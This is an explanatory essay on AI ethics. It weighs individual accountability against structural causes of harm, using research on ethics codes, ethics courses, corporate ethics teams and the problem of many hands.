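# Individual Accountability and Structural Responsibility in AI Ethics

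## What does it mean to say that AI ethics looks for culprits and misses causes?

AI ethics is the branch of research and professional practice that deals with the harm artificial intelligence can do, and with what developers, companies and governments ought to do about it. Its best-known topics are bias in automated decisions, privacy, transparency and accountability. Since the late 2010s a number of critics, many of them close to the field, have argued that its approach to harm is too narrow. When an AI system does damage, the usual response is to repair the system and look for whoever built or used it badly. The critics think the damage often comes from how companies compete, what the law allows and who has power over whom, and that improving the algorithm and punishing a culprit would then leave the cause in place.

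Whether they are right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the meaning of a few words that people use loosely, especially "accountability". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more strictly, as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, though it is enough that they are possible. A company that publishes a report on its algorithms is transparent, but it isn't accountable in this sense until a specific person or body can question it about the report and act if the answers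 are bad.

Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. It is therefore one of the consequences an actor may face when the forum is a court.

Responsibility is broader than accountability and can be backward-looking or forward-looking. Suppose a bank's lending model turns down good applicants from one neighbourhood. Backward-looking responsibility concerns the harm that has already happened, including questions such as who should apologise, pay or lose their job. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help prevent or change something, whether or not one is to blame for it, and here it falls on whoever should now make sure that lending changes. The bank may have both, while a regulator who had no part in the model may have only the forward-looking kind. Accountability in Bovens's sense is backward-looking because actors answer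 to a forum after the fact, though he adds that people who expect to answer for their conduct often adjust it beforehand.

### The boom in principles

Much of the ethics work that the critics object to appeared within a few years, after a series of scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes how, after these and other scandals, many companies, universities and governments concluded that engineers had paid too little attention to ethics and tried to correct this.

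Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, in which the number rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. A wider count in 2019 found 84 sets of guidelines, none of them from Africa or South America. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Companies released toolkits for measuring and improving the fairness of algorithms. Some campaigners wanted engineers to swear an oath like the one doctors take. In 2018 the organisation Data for Democracy, with Bloomberg and a data company called BrightHive, drew up 20 principles for data scientists, including "I will respect human dignity". One crowdsourced list of university courses on technology ethics passed 300 entries.

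Most of this was not accountability by Bovens's definition. Green points out that company boards and principles had no authority to veto a project, and that professional computing societies could not meaningfully punish members who broke their codes.

### The agency approach and what it leaves out

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) calls the prevailing way of thinking the "agency" approach, because it always comes back to some agent who could have acted differently. The technical part of this approach is to make systems fairer, safer or easier to explain, and to be careful about who gets them. The paper's examples include Google's correction of racial bias in its search engine and the pressure on Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition system to government agencies. The other part is accountability, backed by regulation and liability law.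 Google would face legal consequences for releasing a biased algorithm, as would both a company that sold facial recognition for unethical purposes and its customer.

They want to keep all of this, which they call "useful and necessary". Technical work reduces some risks directly. Regulation and liability matter because competition otherwise rewards firms for developing quickly rather than safely, and because unenforced guidelines can delay binding law and encourage people to pass their ethical duty to someone else.

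Schim van der Loeff and colleagues object that the agency approach covers only harms with a culprit. Some harms, which they call systemic risks, come from neither an accident nor malice. In their medical example, reviewers of a study that found antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease worried that publishing it might lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and so breed more resistant bacteria. The finding was useful and nobody had behaved unethically, yet the public could end up worse off. They think AI is especially prone to effects like this because it operates at such scale and changes so fast. They say people neglect these effects because the benefits are obvious while the harms are hard to see, politicians and companies think short-term, and responsibility spread across many parties makes rules hard to write and enforce.

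This part of the argument draws on *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Policy analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, which is either the person who abused the technology or, in an accident, the system that failed and the engineer who might have been more careful. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how those surroundings shape the technology in turn.

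They also offer a rough test, which is to imagine one agent behaving better. If the danger drops a good deal, the accident or misuse perspective fits. If it stays about the same, because someone else would have done much the same thing under the same pressures, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

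Two of their examples show how widely the idea applies. One is a disputed but prominent account of the First World War, in which the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies and so helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. The other is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. Career and market pressures thus played a large part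 in what looked like a technical accident.

The category of structural risk has vague boundaries, because incentives play some part in almost any disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, concedes that the line stays vague even if the label is reserved for cases where structural causes are "especially important". The label has still caught on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, lists structural risks beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions), and defines them as harms where "no single agent is at fault". The plan then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It explains that structural risks are a much bigger category and often have to be handled case by case, although some of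 the technical work will help with them too. That is a fair reason, but the plan also shows how a field can acknowledge structural causes and still put most of its effort elsewhere.

### Cambridge Analytica

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues' main real case is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled voters. In 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported that the firm had harvested information from millions of Facebook users, without their knowledge or permission, to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The public and the regulators focused on who had shared the data, who had used it, and whether that was legal. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues observe that this response did not address the other half of the affair, political micro-targeting, which means using personal data to work out which message will move which voter. Micro-targeting did not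 depend on stolen data, and as they saw it in 2019, nothing in the response hindered its widespread use.

This is a good example of a scandal with an identifiable culprit drawing attention away from a question that has none, but their explanation of it is less convincing. They write that no individual agent could be held accountable for the broader effects on democracy because the causes were structural. But a regulator could have found out who bought and sold the targeting. It lacked a rule against the practice. The claim is more convincing for the cumulative effect. If hundreds of campaigns each send different promises to different voters and public debate falls apart as a result, no single campaign caused that. The case therefore combines a harm that nobody could trace to one campaign with conduct that no rule prohibited, and these call for different responses.

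Their proposals are similarly loose. They want ethics codes that cover structural as well as individual causes, common international standards, more involvement from social scientists and policymakers, independent regulators, liability laws, and ethics committees and risk assessments inside companies. Several of these are tools of the agency approach applied to a wider set of risks. They present the list as preliminary, and their longest example, an AI service whose crop forecasts might cause hoarding and price rises, is hypothetical.

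### Why the guidelines look as they do

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) examined the assumptions behind seven prominent statements of values, including those of OpenAI, Axon's ethics board and the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies. The drafters scrutinised design decisions closely but never gave business decisions the same scrutiny. They treated AI as inevitable, which left "better building" as the only ethical option. The Toronto Declaration, written by human rights groups, came closest to an exception by suggesting that companies "consider not deploying" a system whose risks were too great.

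Greene and colleagues also identified the statements' underlying theory of causes, which is that poor ethics leads to bad design and bad design leads to harm. One of the seven statements, from a community of researchers on fairness in machine learning, says that a human is always ultimately responsible and that "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. This is hard to fault as a defence against buck-passing, but as a general account of what causes harm, it rules out structural causes before anyone has looked at them. Greene and colleagues thought other explanations equally plausible, such as new tools interacting in chaotic ways, or large corporations dominating politics without democratic control. Seven statements, none later than May 2018, are a small sample, but a larger survey found similar gaps.

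*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major AI ethics guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. Only one document covered less visible problems such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data, hardly any discussed political abuses such as micro-targeting, and none mentioned industry funding of AI research. He also thought the guidelines had little effect. Breaking them carried no penalty, and one experiment he cites found that showing software developers a code of ethics made no significant difference to their decisions.

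Hagendorff's remedy is a little surprising after that. He asks for law, independent audits and bodies to hear complaints, but he puts much of his hope in the character of technologists, who should learn to take responsibility and find the courage to refuse work they think wrong. Green is much more doubtful about relying on engineers. He argues that they rarely have the power to change corporate strategy, and that executives can keep them from seeing the full scope of a project. Those who protest often resign or lose their positions while the company carries on. Green traces the harm to business models built on mass data collection, monopoly power, the exploitation of workers, and the exclusion of women, minorities and non-experts from decisions about technology.

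Green also takes up the sharpest accusation against the boom in principles, ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. He was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits, and says industry representatives took them out. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in 2019 that Silicon Valley had promoted "ethical AI" as part of an effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Some scholars replied that he had oversimplified and had ignored the many people in the field who expose and resist harmful technology. Testimony like Metzinger's and Ochigame's is decent evidence that some companies had this motive, but it doesn't establish the more important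 half of the charge, that the principles delayed any particular law.

The dispute over Ochigame also shows that critics and defenders often mean different things by "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a field that already looks beyond technical fixes to public participation, institutions and regulation. But *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of research on fairness in AI, counts 20 articles that criticise practitioners for treating social problems as technical ones. It also counts 10 that argue fairness work reproduces existing hierarchies, partly by treating injustice as a matter of individuals. Both descriptions can be accurate if scholars have moved further beyond technical fixes than the people who build the systems.

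### What the fixes are good for

The obvious reply to all of these critics is that technical fixes and rules for identifiable actors (the people or organisations to whom a particular harm can be traced) prevent real suffering. A widely used American health algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it treated past spending on care as a sign of illness, and people with poor access to care spend less. A developer who picks a better measure spares patients that error now, without waiting for equal access to health care. Access will still be unequal, but that is no reason to keep the bad measure.

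Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues that critics who call AI ethics principles vague and toothless wrongly expect them to act as rules. Principles in applied ethics are more like the provisions of a constitution, which give general direction and which particular communities have to turn into standards. This answers the charge of vagueness fairly well, but it is less reassuring where no community with any power has set those standards.

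Most of the critics accept that fixes help, but they disagree about whether fixes get in the way of deeper reform. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, fear that "debiasing" a dataset can do harm by creating the illusion that the problem is solved, which removes the incentive to deal with its roots. Their study of 526 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences found the treatment of marginalised groups shallow, but a survey of papers can't show that fixes displace reform. That would require finding reforms that failed because a fix had satisfied people.

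Some evidence on what follows when AI does harm complicates the picture of a field obsessed with culprits. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database. Somebody took a step towards attributing responsibility in 47% of them, but only 15% led to any remedy for those affected, and 6% mentioned compensation. Some kind of reform followed in 28%, but legal or policy reform in just 7%. The figures are approximate, because the database relies mainly on public sources such as news reports and a language model did the classifying, with 87% accuracy on types of action when checked against human coders. Even so, attempts to attribute responsibility were clearly more common than remedies or reform. In Bovens's terms, the consequences are often missing, so we can learn little from these incidents about how well accountability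 would work if somebody carried it through.

### Two complaints under one slogan

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "individual". When Green objects to a focus on individuals, he means people, chiefly engineers and managers. When Schim van der Loeff and colleagues write about holding "individual actors" accountable, they mean any identifiable actors, including large corporations. Their examples include Google and companies that sell facial recognition.

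The critics are making two complaints. One is that individuals are held responsible when the organisation they work for should be. The other is that some harms have no identifiable wrongdoer, not even a company. The Uber crash fits the first complaint. It would be odd to blame only the engineers who switched off the brake, but the pressures on them came largely from inside a firm that a court could summon. The railway timetables of 1914 fit the second, since no railway company did anything wrong by running its trains on schedule.

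Bovens answers the first complaint with what he calls corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation directly to account for the collective outcome, without having to work out which official did what. This doesn't help with the second complaint, because there is no organisation to hold to account.

Treating the two as the same can also excuse companies. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no person or organisation was in the wrong. A critic who calls a company's negligence structural to shift blame away from its engineers may also shift it away from the company.

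The two complaints also need different remedies. A law that moved every fine from engineers to their employers would meet the first complaint but leave political micro-targeting unchanged. Strict limits on micro-targeting would help with the second, but an engineer could still take the blame for a decision the board made.

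## Do codes, training and ethics teams change what gets built?

The complaint that individuals bear responsibility that belongs to their employers would matter less if engineers could simply learn to build less harmful systems. Companies, universities and professional societies have tried to help them do so through codes of ethics, ethics courses and specialist staff who advise product teams. Hagendorff and Green disagree about how much engineers themselves can do. A fair amount of evidence now exists on the question, but most of it is people describing their own work, and very little comes from experiments.

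### Codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that Hagendorff cited against codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, offers its code as a basis for ethical decisions, and the experiment tested whether it works as one. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and worked through 11 vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma), most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. For each vignette, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. About half were told that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest were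 told only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

The code had no statistically significant effect on answers to any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 shown the code chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 not shown it.

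Vignettes show what people say they would do when nothing is at stake, so even a positive result would not have shown that a code changes what people do at work. In one way the lack of pressure makes the actual result worse for codes, because the code made no visible difference even to people with no deadline or manager to please. But the comparison group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a particular code with a general assurance. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect, and reading a code once in a questionnaire is a weaker influence than belonging to a profession that teaches and enforces one. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, though others found no effect.

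Nineteen of the students recognised the Dieselgate story, and none of them said they would write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students said they would. This hints that a vivid case might teach more than a list of principles. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow that sort of news may be more scrupulous to begin with.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) also finds codes a poor guide for engineers and proposes that development teams discuss ethics as part of their ordinary work. A team with an open task, such as finding a way to keep birds off a property, can compare several solutions on ethical grounds. The paper acknowledges that decisions made earlier and higher up restrict what engineers can influence, and recommends that they concentrate on what they can still change.

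### Ethics courses

Many universities have added ethics to computer science degrees, either as a separate course or as modules inside technical ones. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of this teaching. In one, first-year students reported more interest in ethics, and more confidence in handling ethical problems, after a single module. A follow-up found the same gain, but several modules in one semester raised students' confidence no more than one did. Scores also fell between semesters, until a new module brought them back up. At Harvard, 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the issues it covered.

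These results are encouraging about attitudes, but it is much less clear whether the teaching changes conduct, because most evaluations rely on students' self-reports and only a few have observed students applying what they learned.

To study a decision with real stakes, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their search for a first job. Respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered in an employer. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.0. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

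The survey then picked out respondents who had applied to a company connected with a practice that worried them, such as military work or invasion of privacy. After seeing examples of what the company had done, 55% said they were less likely to apply for jobs there. Abdalla and colleagues treat this as low, but it could equally be called high if a few examples were enough to put off more than half. Nobody checked whether these people followed through. Many of the reasons for applying anyway were about money and a bad job market. One respondent would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others said that if they refused, the company would hire someone else, which is roughly the situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is meant to detect.

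Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much others shared their worries. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, only 1% thought their field as a whole felt that way. A student who believes that nobody else minds may well be slower to object.

This survey does not show that ethics teaching fails. Nearly all the respondents came from universities that taught ethics in some form, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. Without the teaching, they might have cared even less. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers, who tend to be more socially engaged than average.

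### What happens when an engineer objects

Many people already in the industry feel uneasy about their own work. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as one for surveilling citizens. If both answers are honest, many developers would build things they expect to feel bad about.

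In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what had happened when they had an ethical concern. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Because they looked for people with concerns, their figures don't measure how common any concern is, but the accounts are detailed enough to show which concerns lead to action.

The more a concern called the employer's goals into question, the harder it was to get it addressed. One engineer found a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Everybody was nervous after several well-known crane accidents, and the company launched a big investigation that traced the fault to a data entry error. Objections to a requested feature were harder to get addressed. An engineer who suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand was told that nobody had asked for it.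 Objections to a whole product, such as a model for finding customers likely to take on debts they could not sustain, were harder still. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the business itself and saw no point in saying so. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said.

Widder and colleagues found that shortage of money, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives all limited what engineers could do. Codes and courses mostly address a different problem, which is failing to notice that something is wrong. Widder and colleagues conclude that efforts to improve ethics in the industry should help engineers gain the power to resolve concerns, including by acting together.

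A broader survey gives a somewhat less bleak picture. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, whether or not they had a grievance. Of these, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and most of the questions about taking action went only to them. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Of the 116 who answered a question about raising their views with more senior colleagues, 31 said this rarely or never influenced the final product, while the other 85 reported influence more often than that. These are self-reports, and people may overstate their influence, but the results don't fit the idea that speaking up is futile.

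In the same survey, women were more likely than men to say that they shared their views with senior colleagues and that their employer valued them. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had changed the product. The survey can't separate the effects of race, sex and place, because the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61). A difference between workplaces in Africa and western Europe could produce the same pattern.

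### Ethics as somebody's job

Engineers have other work to do, so a company that takes ethics seriously might hire people to work on it. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls these people "ethics owners" because in Silicon Valley, owning a project means being responsible for it across the company. The researchers interviewed 17 people, most with ethics in their formal role, at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

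Nearly all the ethics owners interviewed said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, but incentives inside their companies favored other goals. One explained that the company rewarded employees for revenue, product launches and the time users spent on its products. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, somebody raised the difficulty of getting ethics into annual staff reviews. One interviewee said, "Ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." Financial pressure from investors often undermined people who wanted to put ethics first, and companies tended to take up ethics only once they were confident of surviving.

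Metcalf and colleagues worry that companies will absorb ethics into their existing beliefs that talent rises on merit, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market should decide. An ethics owner who wants to get anything done has to argue in those terms, and it is hard to criticise a business model while promising that the criticism will be profitable.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews. Of these, 21 were mainly with people who worked or had worked on AI ethics in technology companies, and four were with people elsewhere in machine learning. The researchers explain their findings through decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's stated policies and its practices or results. Teachers may ignore a school's new teaching policy, for example, or follow it carefully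 without their pupils learning any more. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the gap between effort and results, because it is hard to measure whether a product has become fairer.

Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Most of the colleagues ethics workers dealt with were friendly and said they wanted to help. But ethics workers had no authority or budget of their own, so they had to rely on persuasion, and three features of the companies repeatedly made this difficult.

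The product launch mattered most. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would cause delay. Olson and colleagues found something similar, though in very small groups. Of 22 practitioners whose employers put deadlines first when developing features, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. Of 25 whose employers put investors first, 14 said the same about that priority.

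Metrics were another obstacle. Companies judged teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and seldom had an agreed measure of fairness. One intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The third obstacle was constant reorganisation, because people who work by persuasion need to know whom to persuade. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

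In these conditions, people who raised problems bore a lot of the risk. Careers depended on launches and metrics, and people who got in the way of either could damage their own prospects. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he thought he might have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was often worse for women and people from ethnic minorities, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

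Specialist jobs can be insecure too. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recalls that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said that it had moved individual staff into product teams. Working in product teams could help, since ethics workers often complain that they get involved too late, but it could also leave each of them to raise concerns alone with a manager who has a launch deadline.

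Ali and colleagues approached over 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the 25 who took part may not be typical. They also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. This is their most striking evidence about the rest of the industry, but also their weakest because the sample is so small.

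### What has changed since

Much of this research is now several years old. The best guide to more recent practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

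The review describes progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think fairness was relevant to their work, and testing for bias was often left to a few enthusiasts after a public embarrassment. More recent studies describe regular in-house testing, and some teams now look for bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve. Software toolkits for measuring fairness or explaining a model's output, which few practitioners knew before 2022, are now in daily use. Companies have created jobs such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist. Some have replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits, or required products to meet set risk thresholds before release. At a few, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which begins to address the complaint about metrics.

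Part of this trend could come from comparing different people at different times. But one of the studies interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously.

Yet Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies, including the earliest and the latest, report that companies give responsible AI work low priority compared with other AI development. Teams are short of staff and often have to fit their checks into a timetable set by others. Managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups, where survival comes first, find it harder still. Counting the studies that mention the problem shows how widespread the complaint is, but gives little indication of how severe the problem is. Interviewees with responsible AI jobs also have an obvious reason to think their work deserves more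 resources. Still, a few disappointed employees are unlikely to explain a complaint that recurs across so many companies and over six years.

The two findings are compatible because a company can do more of this work than it used to and still rank it below everything else. They also show the risk of counting a new policy or tool as an outcome. More than 120 studies found that even the people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Such a company has adopted the tool and run the test, but its model may be no fairer than before.

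Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, while 106 relied at least partly on interviews. The studies are good evidence of what practitioners do and what they think stands in their way, but are of little help in judging whether a policy, a course or an ethics team makes products less harmful. Hardly anyone has compared products made with and without one.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI and makes one of the fairness toolkits the review discusses. That is a reason for some caution about the review's account of progress, though its finding about low priority is unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies took place in Western countries and dealt with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score or classify people. The evidence is weakest for the firms that build the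 most capable systems. Deng and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied work on generative AI or conditions inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

According to the review, customer demand and the law can both persuade a company to spend money on this work. Practitioners often win support by pointing to the legal risk of doing nothing. This can work even before a law is in force, as it did with the European Union's AI Act. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and the reviewers connect this with the strength of existing privacy law. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation, especially with fines, would make leaders take ethics more seriously.

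However, regulation doesn't guarantee good work. In finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but assigned no one with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up the committees and documents that a regulator expects but changes little else, so decoupling can continue even after the law changes.

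### How much room individuals have

Most of these studies took place in commercial firms, where it is natural to blame the profit motive. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone believes in the cause. The interviewees included police officers, researchers, charity staff and commercial developers.

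Individual judgement shaped some of these systems, and a less thoughtful team could easily have built them differently. The makers of a chatbot for people who might be in danger assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they built it without user accounts, added a quick-exit button, and made sessions reset after two hours of inactivity. In the design of a tool for workers to report their conditions, front-line staff wanted to store photographs so that they could tell apart workers with similar names. The developers left the photographs out because they decided that these could put workers at risk.

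Good intentions were not always enough, though. One developer concluded that a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour needed long contact with the people it would affect, but the developer's fellowship provided neither the money nor the connections for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. Committed people also disagreed. An investigator who used personal data to find traffickers was impatient with privacy and said, "I'm going to exploit those data points as I see fit." Someone else, who built tools for the police, accepted limits on identifying individuals to protect human rights. Both acted on conscience, so an organisation that relies on conscience will get whichever answer its staff hold. Do-Ngoc and Carmel rely on what people told them and did not observe the systems in use, so their study shows that ethical concerns affected the design, but not how much harm this prevented.

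The claim that appeals to individual developers achieve little therefore holds up fairly well for appeals that leave the job unchanged, such as a code to read or a request to care more. It is much weaker where people have the time and authority to act and join the project early enough. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of a project and could then refer the project to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked this arrangement. Somebody still has to notice the problem and argue about it, but they no longer depend on a product manager's goodwill to raise it.

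Executives set launch dates, decide how staff are reviewed and choose who can stop a project. This supports the complaint that individuals are given responsibility that belongs to their organisations. It gives less support to the idea that nobody is responsible, though the investor pressure that so many interviewees describe comes from outside the firm. The engineer who reported the crane fault had to know it was dangerous and be willing to say so, but also needed an employer that was already worried about cranes.

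## Why is it so hard to say who is to blame when an AI system does harm?

To blame someone for a harm, we normally have to show that they helped cause it and could have acted differently. Even then, they may escape blame if they didn't know what they were doing and nobody could reasonably have expected them to know. These conditions are easier to apply to a driver who runs a red light than to a government department or a software company, where many people each contribute a little to the result. Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about public officials, called this difficulty the problem of many hands.

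Thompson thought it was better to judge each official's own contribution than to blame whoever was at the top or everybody collectively. Those were the usual answers, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility.

A later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), rebuts common excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes relies on the same fact, that another person under the same pressures would have done much the same. This may show that replacing one engineer would not have prevented the harm, but on Thompson's argument it doesn't excuse the engineer.

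Ignorance is another common excuse. Thompson replies that it does not excuse executives who should have known that a subordinate was likely to make that kind of mistake, even if they did not foresee the particular one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish a job fast. He also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. For example, it may be possible to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling an oil well, even if no one can say who caused the environmental damage from the spill.

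Even so, Thompson accepts that individual blame can't always account for all the harm. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, the damage may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve this, because it either condemns all the members equally or excuses them all, including those who were partly at fault.

Sometimes an inquiry names no culprit because its members decided not to name one. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". So when an inquiry blames no one, it is worth checking whether assigning blame was one of its aims.

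### What computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders these barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands already existed in ordinary software, where separate teams wrote separate parts and the result depended on other companies' programs and hardware. Machine learning adds more stages. Suppose again that a bank's lending model turns down good applicants from one neighbourhood. One group decided what the model should predict and collected the data. Another chose a type of model, which outsiders may have designed. Developers trained many versions and kept the one that did best on a measure they had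 picked. Another group monitored it after launch. A bias could have come in with the data and grown when the developers chose between versions, and an investigator who looks at any one stage may find only a defensible decision.

Bugs make it harder to assign blame because programmers have long treated them as a natural hazard, like bad weather. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a model makes errors even when everybody has done their job properly. They imagine a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can reply that they expected some misses. That is true, but it leaves out the people who decided that 94% was good enough and that no doctor needed to check the results.

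People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Companies can also use mathematics to deflect blame. When ProPublica reported racial bias in the algorithm used in American criminal courts, its maker, Northpointe, answered that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one on which its product showed no bias. A company in that position still has to choose a definition, and others can ask it to defend the choice. Cooper and colleagues add that developers can switch between excuses. If the overall error rate doesn't excuse a particular mistake, they can call it a bug, and if nobody accepts that, they can say the system performed to specification.

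In cases of ownership without liability, the responsible company may be easy to identify but hard to hold accountable. It claims the software as its property and may refuse to let independent auditors examine it on the grounds of trade secrecy, while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

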